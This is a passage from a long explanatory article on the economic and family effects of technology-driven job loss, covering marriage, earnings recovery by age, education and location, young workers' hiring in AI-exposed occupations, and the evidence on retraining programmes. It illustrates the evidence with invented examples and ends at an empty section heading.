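Kelly Services, a staffing company, wrote in its *Need to Know Briefing* newsletter that the displaced workers are "less likely to marry." That is a stronger claim than Lichtenberg's, which is about being married at a given age. The share who are married can be lower because people marry later, because some never marry, or because more divorce. The invented figures below illustrate each case.

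| Invented group of 100 people | Married at 30 | Married at 40 | Married at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Displaced, marry later | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| Displaced, some never marry | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Displaced, more divorces | 60 | 67 | 65 |

"At any given age" is Lichtenberg's paraphrase and may cover only the ages at which most people marry. Taken literally, it would rule out a simple delay, because people who marry late eventually catch up. Data on the older cohort could show whether marriages were only delayed, since its members are now all in their sixties. The younger cohort's members are only in their forties, so some who have never married may still do so.

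### How a layoff could affect marriage

Most obviously, a pay cut can delay marriage because a couple may wait until they can afford a wedding, or the life they expect to have afterward. What they expect seems to depend on how well their neighbours live. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, cite research by Watson and McLanahan, who found that poor men in rich cities marry less often than poor men elsewhere.

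Even if their pay recovers, people who have lost one job and fear losing another may not want to marry, and their partners may feel the same way. Moving to another city for work can also end a relationship.

Being single could also make job loss more likely, or something else could cause both. An employer choosing between two clerks may keep the one with a family to support. A man who drinks heavily is more likely to lose his job and to stay single, whatever happens to his occupation. The comparison with Denise makes this problem worse, because people in her group may have unusually steady lives.

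Researchers can avoid much of the problem by studying places instead of people, because a town's mix of industries in 1990 doesn't depend on which residents later drank too much. Two studies examine marriage this way, but neither covers home buying.

### Import competition and marriage

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, studied 722 local labour markets covering the US mainland between 1990 and 2014. They measured how exposed each was to competition from China:

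rise in local exposure = Σⱼ (industry *j*'s share of local jobs in 1990) × (growth in Chinese imports in industry *j*, relative to the size of its US market)

If 10% of a town's jobs were in furniture making and Chinese furniture imports grew by 20% of the US furniture market, furniture would add two points to the town's exposure. The average rise in exposure was about one point per decade.

Imports can also rise because American factories are failing for reasons unrelated to China. To isolate the part of the increase caused by changes in China, Autor and colleagues used the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. They also controlled for how many local jobs were easy to automate, so their results reflect the effects of trade rather than automation.

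They split each area's exposure between men's jobs and women's jobs. For example, the exposed jobs are mostly men's in a furniture town where men hold most of the factory jobs, and mostly women's in a town with many sewing rooms. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on women aged 18 to 39 of a one-point rise in exposure over a decade.

| Women aged 18–39 | All jobs | Men's jobs | Women's jobs |
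|---|---|---|---|
| Currently married | −0.95 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| Never married | +1.2 | +4.2 | −2.3 |

Marriage became less common where men's jobs disappeared and more common where women's jobs did. Autor and colleagues connect this to the economist Gary Becker's theory that couples gain from marriage partly because one partner can specialise in earning and the other in running the home. The gain is larger when the partners' earning power differs more. Men usually earned more, so a fall in men's pay narrowed the difference and a fall in women's pay widened it.

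The sociologist William Julius Wilson offered a simpler explanation, that marriage declines when fewer men have secure jobs, however much women earn. Men in the exposed areas became worse off both in absolute terms and relative to women, so Autor and colleagues could not cleanly separate the two explanations.

Joblessness and early death, along with lower pay, made young men scarcer or less attractive as husbands. In the exposed areas, more men aged 18 to 25 were neither working nor studying. A one-point rise in exposure also increased the gap between men's and women's deaths at ages 20 to 39 by about 64 per 100,000 over a decade. Drug and alcohol poisoning accounted for 30% of that increase.

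The effect on marriage is modest. Autor and colleagues calculate that competition from China reduced the share of young women who were married by 2.4 percentage points between 1990 and 2014, out of a total fall of 16.7 points. The share living with an unmarried partner also fell slightly, so couples weren't simply living together instead of marrying. The study only covers women up to age 39, so it can't distinguish those who marry later from those who never marry.

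These results make it harder to tell what Goldman's finding means for someone like Carol. Most typists were women, and if closing typing pools had the same effect as closing sewing rooms, it should have made marriage more common. Perhaps men account for most of the lower marriage rate that Mei and Rindels found, but the news stories don't give separate results for men and women. Autor and colleagues also measured everyone in an area, including people who kept their jobs, so women who lost their own jobs may have fared differently from their neighbours.

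### Robots, divorce and births

Anelli and colleagues studied a technology, robots, so their work is closer to the April study's subject. They followed 741 local labour markets from 2005 to 2016, using census survey data on people aged 16 to 50. They measured each area's exposure by combining its historical mix of industries with the number of robots those industries later adopted nationwide. American industries might adopt robots for reasons connected to local family trends, so the researchers used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to isolate their effect.

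Robots hurt men's employment and earnings more than women's. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure narrowed the income gap between men and women by 4.2%. The effects on families were:

| Outcome | Change per standard deviation of robot exposure |
|---|---|
| Marriages | 1% lower (could be chance) |
| Divorces | 9% higher |
| Unmarried couples living together | 10% higher |
| Births to married women | 12% lower |
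| Births to unmarried women | 15% higher |
| All births | No change |

These figures are percentage changes, not percentage points. The results held when Anelli and colleagues accounted for import competition. The published version, *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024), reports the same pattern for marriage, divorce and cohabitation.

Imports seem to have kept young people from marrying, while robots mostly led to divorce and to more couples living together without marrying. Part of the difference may come from the periods studied, since living together was more common by 2005 than in 1990. If earlier technologies affected families as robots did, some of the marriage gap Goldman found could come from divorce, which neither "delay" nor "less likely to marry" describes.

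Couples who postpone having children may be more likely to have them later if their prospects recover. After recessions, couples have some, but not all, of the children they postponed. Anelli and colleagues doubt that this would happen with robots, because robots change workers' prospects permanently.

Better pay may not reverse the effect on marriage either. The Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s raised the wages of men with little education, and marriage rates rose too. When fracking more recently raised the wages of similar men, births increased but marriage rates didn't. Anelli and colleagues suggest that social norms had changed by then.

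## Why younger, educated and urban workers lost less

Lichtenberg reports that younger, college-educated and urban workers displaced by technology had cumulative earnings losses "roughly half as large" as those of other technology-displaced workers over the ten years after the job loss. People who had spent less time in the lost job also did better, but the news stories don't include a figure for them.

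In the $50,000 example, Carol earned $27,500 less than Denise over the decade if the gap widened evenly. Suppose 100 workers displaced by technology lost that much on average, and half of them belonged to the group that lost less. Those 50 would have lost about $18,300 each, and the other 50 about $36,700 each.

### One figure for three traits

It isn't clear which groups Mei and Rindels compared. They may have compared young workers with old ones, graduates with non-graduates, and city workers with rural ones, and found that the first group in each pair lost about half as much. Or they may have compared workers who had all three traits with everyone else, in which case youth alone could explain the whole difference.

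Comparing workers separately by age, education and location still wouldn't show how much each trait matters, because the traits overlap. Suppose graduates lose $20,000 and non-graduates $40,000, wherever they live. If 60% of displaced city workers have degrees but only 20% of rural ones do, city workers lose $28,000 on average and rural workers $36,000. City workers lose $8,000 less even though living in a city has no effect in this example. Mei and Rindels could have avoided this problem by estimating all the effects together, but no news story reports whether they did. The overlap in this example makes city workers' losses only 22% smaller, so if they found that each group lost half as much as other workers, one trait probably doesn't explain all three differences.

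"Half as large" is also ambiguous between dollars and shares of pay. If a 25-year-old earning $30,000 a year and a 45-year-old earning $50,000 each lose 5% of a decade's pay, they lose $15,000 and $25,000. The younger worker's loss is 40% smaller in dollars even though the percentage is the same. Graduates usually earn more than other workers, so the same percentage loss would be larger in dollars for them.

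### Youth and short service

Mei and Rindels say younger, educated and urban workers lost less because they changed occupation more readily and moved up into more analytical work. Lichtenberg quotes Mei as later writing that workers with shorter service did better "likely because their skills were less occupation-specific and therefore more transferable".

Suppose Amy, 26, has worked in Carol's typing pool for two years. She earns little extra for typing fast, so she can leave typing without much of a pay cut. A nearby insurer hires her as a claims assistant, partly because she could stay for 30 years and repay the cost of training her. By 35 she decides which claims to investigate, an abstract task that word processors make easier. Carol could learn the same job, but she would start again on trainee pay and have fewer years to work her way up.

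*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews other research that supports parts of this explanation. Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved into more demanding jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less demanding jobs never did. Another study found that older workers who lose their jobs are less likely to retrain, relocate or change occupation. Couch and Placzek found that older workers' earnings losses in Connecticut were more than twice those of younger workers.

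The kind of technology seems to matter too. Kogan, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller linked patents to occupations' tasks and to US earnings records for 1978 to 2016, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI. Technologies that replaced labour cut exposed workers' earnings by 2% to 3% over five years. Technologies that made labour more productive cut the earnings of people already in the occupation by 1% to 2%, with older and higher-paid workers losing the most, but raised new entrants' earnings by 2% to 4%. Knowledge of the old system loses its value, which hurts experienced workers but not newcomers, who can learn the new system from the start. Word processors did some of both, eliminating typing jobs and making other office workers more productive.

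But young people's advantage may depend on whether the economy is growing or in recession. In Davis and von Wachter's US data, young men lost a smaller share of their future earnings than men in their forties only if they were laid off in an expansion. Those data cover mass layoffs of every kind, but if employers automate mostly in recessions, many workers displaced by technology will lose their jobs at a time when being young is less of an advantage.

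A ten-year window also understates young workers' losses, because someone displaced at 27 may work for another 40 years, and a small shortfall in pay can build up over that time. Manning and Aguirre cite one recent study in which the youngest and oldest displaced workers lost more than those in between.

### Degrees and cities

The evidence on education is mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite Braga's finding that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost about 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for people who hadn't finished high school. Braga's explanation is that graduates had received more training from their old employer, which was worth little elsewhere. People on low pay also have less to lose. In Sweden, however, Athey and colleagues found that more educated workers had smaller losses.

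How much education protects a worker's pay may depend on the type of layoff. An engineer who knows one factory's machines can't use that knowledge after the factory closes, even if engineers are in demand elsewhere. When technology shrinks a whole occupation, the ability to move into another one may matter more, and a degree opens many jobs that employers would never offer someone without one. That would fit the April study's finding that educated workers lost less, though no published figure tests this explanation.

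The case that city workers lose less is stronger. Athey and colleagues found that population density was among the best predictors of how much Swedish workers lost, even after accounting for many characteristics of the workers and their workplaces. But the usual explanation is almost the reverse of Goldman's. Bleakley and Lin found that displaced Americans in denser labour markets were slightly less likely to change occupation. With more employers nearby, a laid-off cook can find another cooking job and keep using her skills.

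That advantage helps a typist much less when every office in the city is buying word processors. The city is more likely to help her by offering a choice of other work. Manning and Aguirre cite research finding that cities with varied economies, where occupations require similar skills, offer job-seekers better opportunities. City workers in the April study may therefore have changed occupation more often than rural ones, as Goldman's explanation implies, even though displaced city workers in general do so less often.

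### The young people whom firms aren't hiring

The headline on Lichtenberg's April story was that "Gen Z isn't the most at risk." Eight weeks later, Fortune ran another story on Goldman's research, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In August, Goldman's economists reported that AI displacement could be stronger among entry-level employees, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026).

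*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known evidence for the gloomier view. The three Stanford economists first released it in August 2025 and updated it a year later. They used records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, all at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

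They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10%. The main result comes from dividing one by the other:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

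Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no such gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

The 19% is easy to mistake for the share of young people whom AI has put out of work. The two most exposed groups held about 57% of young workers' jobs in November 2022, so the changes for every 100 young workers look like this:

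| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In more exposed occupations | 57 | 51 |
| In less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Total employment fell by only 2%. If some of the six people missing from exposed jobs are among the four extra people in other jobs, each of them widens the gap twice, because their move shrinks the exposed group and enlarges the group it is compared with.

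Most of the change came from hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. A firm can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer replacements. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers aged 22 to 25. Each year 40% of them turn 26 or quit, and the firm hires 40 replacements. If it cuts hiring to 34 a year, it has 94 young claims handlers after one year, 90 after two and 88 after three.

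Unlike AI so far, earlier technologies usually increased departures more than they reduced hiring. Zhao reports that in Goldman's October study of 25 disrupted occupations, the share of workers leaving each year rose in 19, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in only 13, by 0.7 points. A study of displaced workers should therefore capture more of the harm from past technologies than from AI so far.

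Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI would affect beginners first because new graduates mostly offer knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well. Experienced workers also know things they learned on the job that nobody wrote down. To test whether the kind of AI use matters, the economists used data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed whole tasks to the model, and was flat or rising where people used it more as an aid.

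This helps explain how experience can make a worker less likely to be laid off but also make her lose more pay if she is. An employer has good reason to keep a claims manager who has handled difficult cases for 20 years. But if it cuts her job, other employers may have little use for much of what she knows.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, and some of their own checks weaken the result. The most important check accounts for education. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points and left only weak evidence for it.

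One explanation is that something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Another is that AI replaces what graduates learn in college, so adjusting for education also removes part of the effect of AI. The two are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. But among occupations with few graduates, young workers' employment still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which is hard to explain by schooling alone.

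Employment in exposed occupations rose sharply relative to other work early in the pandemic, then began to fall in mid-2020. That was more than two years before ChatGPT's release, which also makes the decline harder to attribute to ChatGPT. Young workers' relative employment fell 30 points from its peak. About 13 of those points reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level. A return to normal should have ended by late 2022, so it can't explain the later decline, but some other long-running change might.

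Remote work is one possible explanation, since new staff are harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that AI exposure mattered much less once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as the payroll data allowed and still found a link to AI. Rising interest rates look less important, because accounting for them left the 18-point estimate unchanged. A general hiring slowdown could also hurt beginners most, because they have no job to stay in.

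The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only about 2 points in the survey, and that 2-point gap could be due to chance. ADP's sample contains few very small firms, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to employers it doesn't cover. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two estimates are close, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health and public administration, and recent changes to the survey's population weights may account for part of it.

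Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that their estimates comparing workers within the same firm have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. The evidence that white-collar employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI is fairly strong, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites similar findings from other researchers in the US and Britain. How much of that is due to AI is much less certain, and 19% is probably too high for the whole economy.

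### A 23-year-old who isn't hired

Maya, a hypothetical worker, finishes college at 22 and spends a year applying for office jobs. The insurer in the earlier example would once have hired her as one of 40 new claims handlers, at $45,000 a year, but it now hires only 34. At 23 she takes a full-time job in a café for $32,000.

She earns $13,000 a year less than she would have as a claims handler, but like the trainee travel agent in the earlier example, she doesn't count as displaced. She could end up in Denise's group in a study like Goldman's. If the café closes two years later, she will count as displaced, but from a café job. She can't be identified in the payroll data either, which show one fewer claims handler and, if the café is in the sample, one more café worker.

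Suppose that in the same year the insurer lays off two young claims handlers, who each lose $5,000 in pay. A study of displaced workers would record their combined $10,000 loss. It would leave out Maya and the five others the insurer didn't hire, who together lose $78,000 if they all end up in jobs like hers.

The April study and the payroll research therefore don't contradict each other. Among people who lost a job to technology, the young recovered better in the past, and in Goldman's October data those under 35 have again returned to full-time work sooner. But young people also seem less likely to get an exposed job to begin with. A bad start can lower pay for years, as it did for some people who graduated in recessions, according to research that Manning and Aguirre cite.

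Reduced hiring may make displaced young workers look more resilient. If the insurer turns away its six weakest applicants, the young workers it later lays off will be stronger candidates than those it laid off before. They should find work faster, even if the job market for people their age is worse.

### Exposed workers with the fewest resources

To find out which workers would struggle most if AI did eliminate their jobs, Manning and Aguirre scored 356 occupations that cover about 96% of the US workforce. The score combines savings, how well the occupation's skills transfer to other jobs, how densely employed its workers' local areas are, and the share of workers aged 55 or over:

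raw score = (savings + skill transferability + density − share aged 55 or over) ÷ 4

Manning and Aguirre first measured how far each occupation was from the average on each of the four factors, in standard deviations. An occupation whose workers are one standard deviation below average on savings and average on the other three gets a raw score of −0.25. They then ranked the occupations by raw score, weighting each by its number of workers, so a final score of 14 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed to adapt than only 14% of US workers.

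AI-exposed workers tend to be better prepared than most to cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for preparedness. But 6.1 million are in occupations that score in the bottom quarter, and most of those are office support jobs.

| Highly exposed occupation | Workers | Score out of 100 |
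|---|---|---|
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 11 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants* | 1.7 million | 14 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 157,000 | 15 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 22 |
| Medical secretaries and assistants | 831,000 | 23 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 341,000 | 99 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 100 |

*Except legal, medical and executive.

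About 5 million of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers are secretaries, general office clerks or medical secretaries. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that women hold 86% of the jobs in this group. Carol would probably be in this group if she were working today.

The ranking broadly matches the April study's finding that age, education and place matter, but it isn't independent confirmation. Manning and Aguirre chose the four factors because earlier research on displaced workers had found them important, and they didn't check the scores against what happened to people who lost jobs. They also weighted the factors equally for simplicity, though savings may deserve less weight if the aim is to predict pay. In one study they cite, severance worth two months' earnings let people search longer for work but didn't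 noticeably improve their wages.

An occupation's average score can also hide large differences between workers. A 28-year-old secretary in Chicago with $40,000 in the bank gets the same score as a 61-year-old secretary in Laramie, Wyoming, with no savings. The share of highly exposed workers with low scores is greatest in some college towns, including Laramie, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois. Universities and state governments employ many clerks there, and someone who loses an office job in a small town may have few other potential employers.

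## What retraining changed

In the April study, according to Lichtenberg, workers who lost jobs to technology and took a vocational or technical programme within three years had about two percentage points more cumulative wage growth over the next decade than those who didn't. Their probability of becoming unemployed again was 10 percentage points lower.

### Two points out of ten

In the $50,000 example, two more percentage points of growth would raise Carol's pay in the tenth year from $55,000 to $56,000, closing a fifth of her gap with Denise. If the raise built up evenly, she would earn $5,500 more over the decade. But a course that kept her out of work for five extra months would cost her about $20,000 in pay, so on wages alone it wouldn't pay off within ten years, even with free tuition.

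The effect on job security could be much larger, but Lichtenberg doesn't say what share of the workers who didn't retrain became unemployed again. A 10-point drop would cut the risk by a quarter if that share was 40%, and by half if it was 20%.

Mei and Rindels' explanation, in a passage that Wallace quotes, is that people who retrained usually moved up into jobs with "higher abstract content". These jobs need advanced skills and combine well with computers, which made them harder to automate, but they may offer less protection against AI.

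A move like this can protect a worker's job without raising her pay much. Suppose Carol takes a course in computer support, and an insurer hires her to help its managers with their word processors. As a beginner, she starts on $48,000, slightly less than the mail room would have paid. Seven years later the mail room closes, but the help desk stays open. The course saved her from a second layoff, but it couldn't replace the years of experience that had raised her pay as a typist.

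Avoiding layoffs could also account for some of the extra wage growth. If a second layoff lowers later pay by 10%, reducing the chance of one by 10 percentage points raises average pay by 1%. About half of the two extra points of wage growth could then come from steadier work, and the other half from employers paying more for the new skills.

### Who signs up for a course?

These results don't show that retraining caused the improvement, because displaced workers chose whether to retrain. Those who did may have been more determined, or may have had a working spouse who could pay the bills. Younger people also have more years to benefit from a course, and they tend to recover better anyway.

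Selection alone could produce both of the study's figures. Suppose technology displaces 100 typists, 48 of whom are persistent job-hunters. Their pay will grow by 13% over the decade, and they have a 20% chance of becoming unemployed again. The other 52 give up easily. Their pay will grow by 8%, and they have a 45% chance of becoming unemployed again. A retraining course has no effect on anyone, but the persistent typists are more likely to take it.

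| Invented group | Persistent | Give up easily | Average wage growth | Unemployed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 16 | 4 | 12% | 25% |
| Did not retrain | 32 | 48 | 10% | 35% |

Although the course did nothing, the retrained typists do better by two points on pay and 10 points on unemployment, the same gaps as in the study.

The three-year window is also a problem because a worker who quickly finds a good job may then get training from her new employer, so that the job led to the training. Selection can also work the other way, since someone who finds well-paid work within a month has little reason to retrain. Mei and Rindels may have adjusted for age, education and earlier pay, but that can't remove differences in determination that the surveys didn't measure.

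### The federal training experiment

Random assignment avoids this problem because determined people are then equally common among those who are offered training and those who aren't. The US Department of Labor commissioned such an experiment on two of its largest programmes for adult job-seekers, and Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the results.

Between late 2011 and early 2013, staff at job centres in 28 areas enrolled more than 35,000 people. A lottery decided what each person could receive for the next 15 months. One group could use only basic services, such as the centre's computers and job listings. A second could also get one-on-one help from staff, and a third could get all of this plus funding for a course.

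The offer of funding produced no measurable gain in earnings over 30 months, but Mathematica calls this evidence inconclusive. Many people without the offer paid for a course themselves or found another grant. Of those offered funding, 50% enrolled in training, compared with 41% of those offered staff help alone. With a difference of nine points, a course that raised each extra trainee's pay by $4,000 a year would have raised the whole group's average by just $360.

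Mathematica's best estimate is that offering the funding cost society about $5,000 per person over the 30 months, after counting any benefits, and more than $11,000 per laid-off worker. Most of the cost was lost pay, especially in the early months when more people were studying. Using administrative records instead of survey answers cuts the $5,000 estimate by about half, and the cost could disappear over a longer period. An average gain of $52 a quarter for the rest of people's working lives would cover it.

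Only about 40% of people who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it, and roughly one in five trainees with access to the funding dropped out.

Staff help did better, raising earnings by $7,100 over 30 months in the survey, or by $3,300 over three years in administrative records. People who could get this help averaged only 27 more minutes of one-on-one assistance than those who couldn't, along with more workshops and skills assessments. Such a large gain from so little contact is surprising, and the lower estimate is easier to believe. Still, the result suggests that Carol might benefit from an hour with a good adviser before she commits to a long course.

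### Longer courses for workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme dating from 1974, paid for longer training for people who had lost jobs to imports or offshoring. Government investigators decided whether trade had caused each layoff, and some approved claims more readily than others, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could have different chances of approval depending on who handled their case. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used these differences to estimate the programme's effects on about 300,000 displaced workers.

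Workers who took up the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later their total earnings were about $50,000 higher than those of similar workers who hadn't retrained. Higher wages accounted for a third of the gain. In areas with high unemployment, the programme also made people more likely to change industry and move to another local labour market.

The yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman's explanation is that many courses taught skills that soon went out of date, and the gains faded only in states where training was short.

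If Mei and Rindels compared only starting pay with pay ten years later, the two-point gain they found could understate what retraining was worth, because that comparison can miss a benefit that comes early and then fades. Suppose two displaced typists restart on $48,500 and both earn $55,000 ten years later. If one retrained and reached $55,000 in her third year, while the other reached it only in her tenth, their pay grew by the same amount, but the retrained typist earned more in total over the decade.

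The trade programme spent about $10,000 a year on each worker's training for two years, plus $15,000 a year on extended unemployment benefits. Hyman estimates the return on these costs and the lost pay at between 0% and 9.1%, and considers this a lower bound, partly because not everyone with an approved claim used the benefits. The estimate also reflects borderline claims, which only a lenient investigator would approve, so clear-cut cases might turn out differently.

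The timing of retraining may also matter. Hyman discusses an earlier study that found little benefit from the same programme. That study followed people laid off shortly before the 2007–2009 recession, and many of them would have finished their courses when few employers were hiring.

### Training aimed at one industry

The most encouraging results come from programmes that train people for specific jobs that local employers struggle to fill. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of eight such programmes with a total of 6,465 participants. Earnings were 14% to 38% higher in the year after training. The three evaluations with longer follow-up still found gains of 12% to 34% five to eleven years after people entered the trials.

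The programmes screened applicants before the lottery for places. Many required a certain level of reading and mathematics, and having to attend interviews tested applicants' motivation. Since everyone in the lottery had passed this screening, motivation can't explain why people who won a place earned more than those who didn't. But the results may not hold for people who would have failed the screening. Most participants also had low incomes and no college degree, and one programme took only 18- to 24-year-olds, so few resembled a clerk laid off after 20 years with one employer.

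Results varied a lot between providers, even with the same design. Schaberg and Greenberg (2020), in *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy*, followed 2,564 people who entered the WorkAdvance trial at four sites. The table shows their earnings in 2018, five to eight years after most had joined.

| Provider | Target industry | Average earnings without the programme | Gain from the programme |
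|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | Information technology | $32,122 | $6,281 |
| St. Nicks Alliance, New York | Environmental clean-up | $23,822 | $2,849* |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care and manufacturing | $18,338 | $1,404* |
| Madison Strategies Group, Oklahoma | Transport and manufacturing | $20,461 | $787* |

*Could be chance.

Per Scholas had already run this kind of programme for years, while two of the others built theirs largely from scratch. The average gain across all four sites was $2,716. The providers spent about $5,200 to $6,700 per participant, and Schaberg and Greenberg estimate that the benefits exceeded the costs at every site.

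No site increased the share of people with a job, so the gains came from better pay. In the April study, retraining seemed to help more with job security than with pay, but that study used a different measure. Someone who loses a job in March and finds another in May has become unemployed again by the April study's measure, but counts as employed that year in the trial. Unemployment was also low in 2018, so most people in the trial would have found some kind of work without the programme.

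### Retraining workers whose jobs are exposed to AI

Most people who use the federal programmes don't make the upward moves that Mei and Rindels describe. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analysed about 23 million periods of participation, starting in 2017. Where the records included enough information, 45% of participants returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. The typical participant's new work was about as routine as the old. Only about 5% of participants received any training, so these figures mainly describe people who got help looking for work. Apprenticeships had some of the best results but made up only 2% of the training in 2023–24.

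Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied people who did train. They matched each of about 108,000 periods of training between 2012 and 2023 with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Both people in each pair came from the same broad occupational group, had similar exposure to AI, and left the programme in the same year.

Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI later earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the workers they were matched with. This gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained $1,039 per quarter, 29% less than the average for exposed workers. Training for less exposed work therefore seems to have raised earnings more than training for other highly exposed work.

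Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who left them and trained tended to move into work that was better paid and more exposed to AI than their matches' work. The estimate is a share of occupations, not of displaced workers who will retrain successfully.

Mathematica found no clear benefit from an earlier version of the same programmes, but its experiment doesn't rule out a gain of $1,470 a quarter from retraining. Training rates differed by only nine points between the groups, so a gain of that size would have averaged about $130 per person in the experiment. In the administrative records, people offered training funds earned $105 to $199 a quarter more in the final year. Those differences could be due to chance, and the survey showed losses instead, so they don't confirm the newer estimate.

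Selection is still a concern. Hyman and colleagues treat entry into training as somewhat more random because caseworkers help decide who enters, but a caseworker might favour the applicants most likely to succeed. The occupation data needed for the study existed for only 22% of training periods. The follow-up lasts only three quarters, which is too short to detect the fading that Hyman found among workers displaced by trade.

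Most of the gains also came in recent years, when employers were short of workers. In a revised version of the paper, with data to 2024, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) put the gain for workers from exposed occupations at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. The same courses might help people much less if they lose their jobs in a recession, when Carol would need the help most.

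### Wage insurance, income support and training

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. It could suit a 58-year-old typist who has little time to benefit from a long course. From 2002, the trade programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over. Jacobs and Canedy cite research suggesting that it helped people return to work sooner and increased their total earnings in the longer run.

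The main weakness of wage insurance is that it covers the initial pay cut, while most of the loss in the April study built up later. Suppose a scheme pays half the difference between old and new pay for two years. Carol's pay falls by $1,500 a year, so she receives $750 a year, or $1,500 in total, a small fraction of the roughly $32,500 she could lose over the decade. Someone whose pay fell by 30% would receive $15,000 from the same scheme.

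Income support, such as longer unemployment benefits, would help Carol pay her rent without using up her house deposit. She could also wait for a better job than sorting mail, or afford to take a course. Hyman found no evidence that the trade programme's payments delayed the search for work, though a common objection to benefits is that they discourage it. The bigger limitation is that the benefits stop once she finds a job, and most of her losses come after that. Hyman's evidence also suggests that the training, rather than the payments, produced the lasting gains.

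Training has the best chance of raising Carol's pay several years later, but its results depend heavily on the course and on who takes it. Expanding the best programmes would require more experienced providers and more employers with good jobs to fill, and perhaps admitting people who would fail the current screening. Federal spending is also low. Jacobs and Canedy cite figures of about $500 million a year for 200,000 training vouchers, or $2,500 each, compared with about $20,000 per worker for training under the trade programme.

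Training and financial support can work together, since few displaced workers can study for a year without an income. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends combining compensation with help in adjusting, and makes speed one of its main principles. A worker who waits months for approval may already have taken a lower-paid job.

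Officials running a scheme reserved for workers displaced by technology would also have to decide who qualifies. The Century Foundation has proposed extending the trade programme to people displaced by automation, using an official list of affected occupations and information about each job loss. With the list alone, a bank teller whose branch closed in a merger would qualify, but a canteen cook whose employer installed vending machines would not. The foundation would also cover permanent job losses caused by trade and major changes in government policy, so fewer claims would depend on whether an official attributed the loss to automation or imports.

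## Whether earlier technologies are a guide to AI

Mei and Rindels' warning about AI depends on an argument that they didn't spell out step by step:

1. Workers displaced by earlier technologies suffered lasting losses.
2. Falling demand for their skills was a main cause.
3. AI will displace many workers.
4. AI will lower demand for those workers' skills in a similar way.
5. So workers displaced by AI will probably suffer lasting losses too.

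The ten-year earnings gap supports premise 1, though other things may explain part of the gap. The moves into more routine work support premise 2. Premises 3 and 4 are forecasts. If premise 3 is wrong, AI will displace few people and the problem will be much smaller, though those people could still fare as badly as Carol. If premise 4 is wrong, we can learn little from the April study about the people AI displaces.

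### From a productivity gain to 15 million workers

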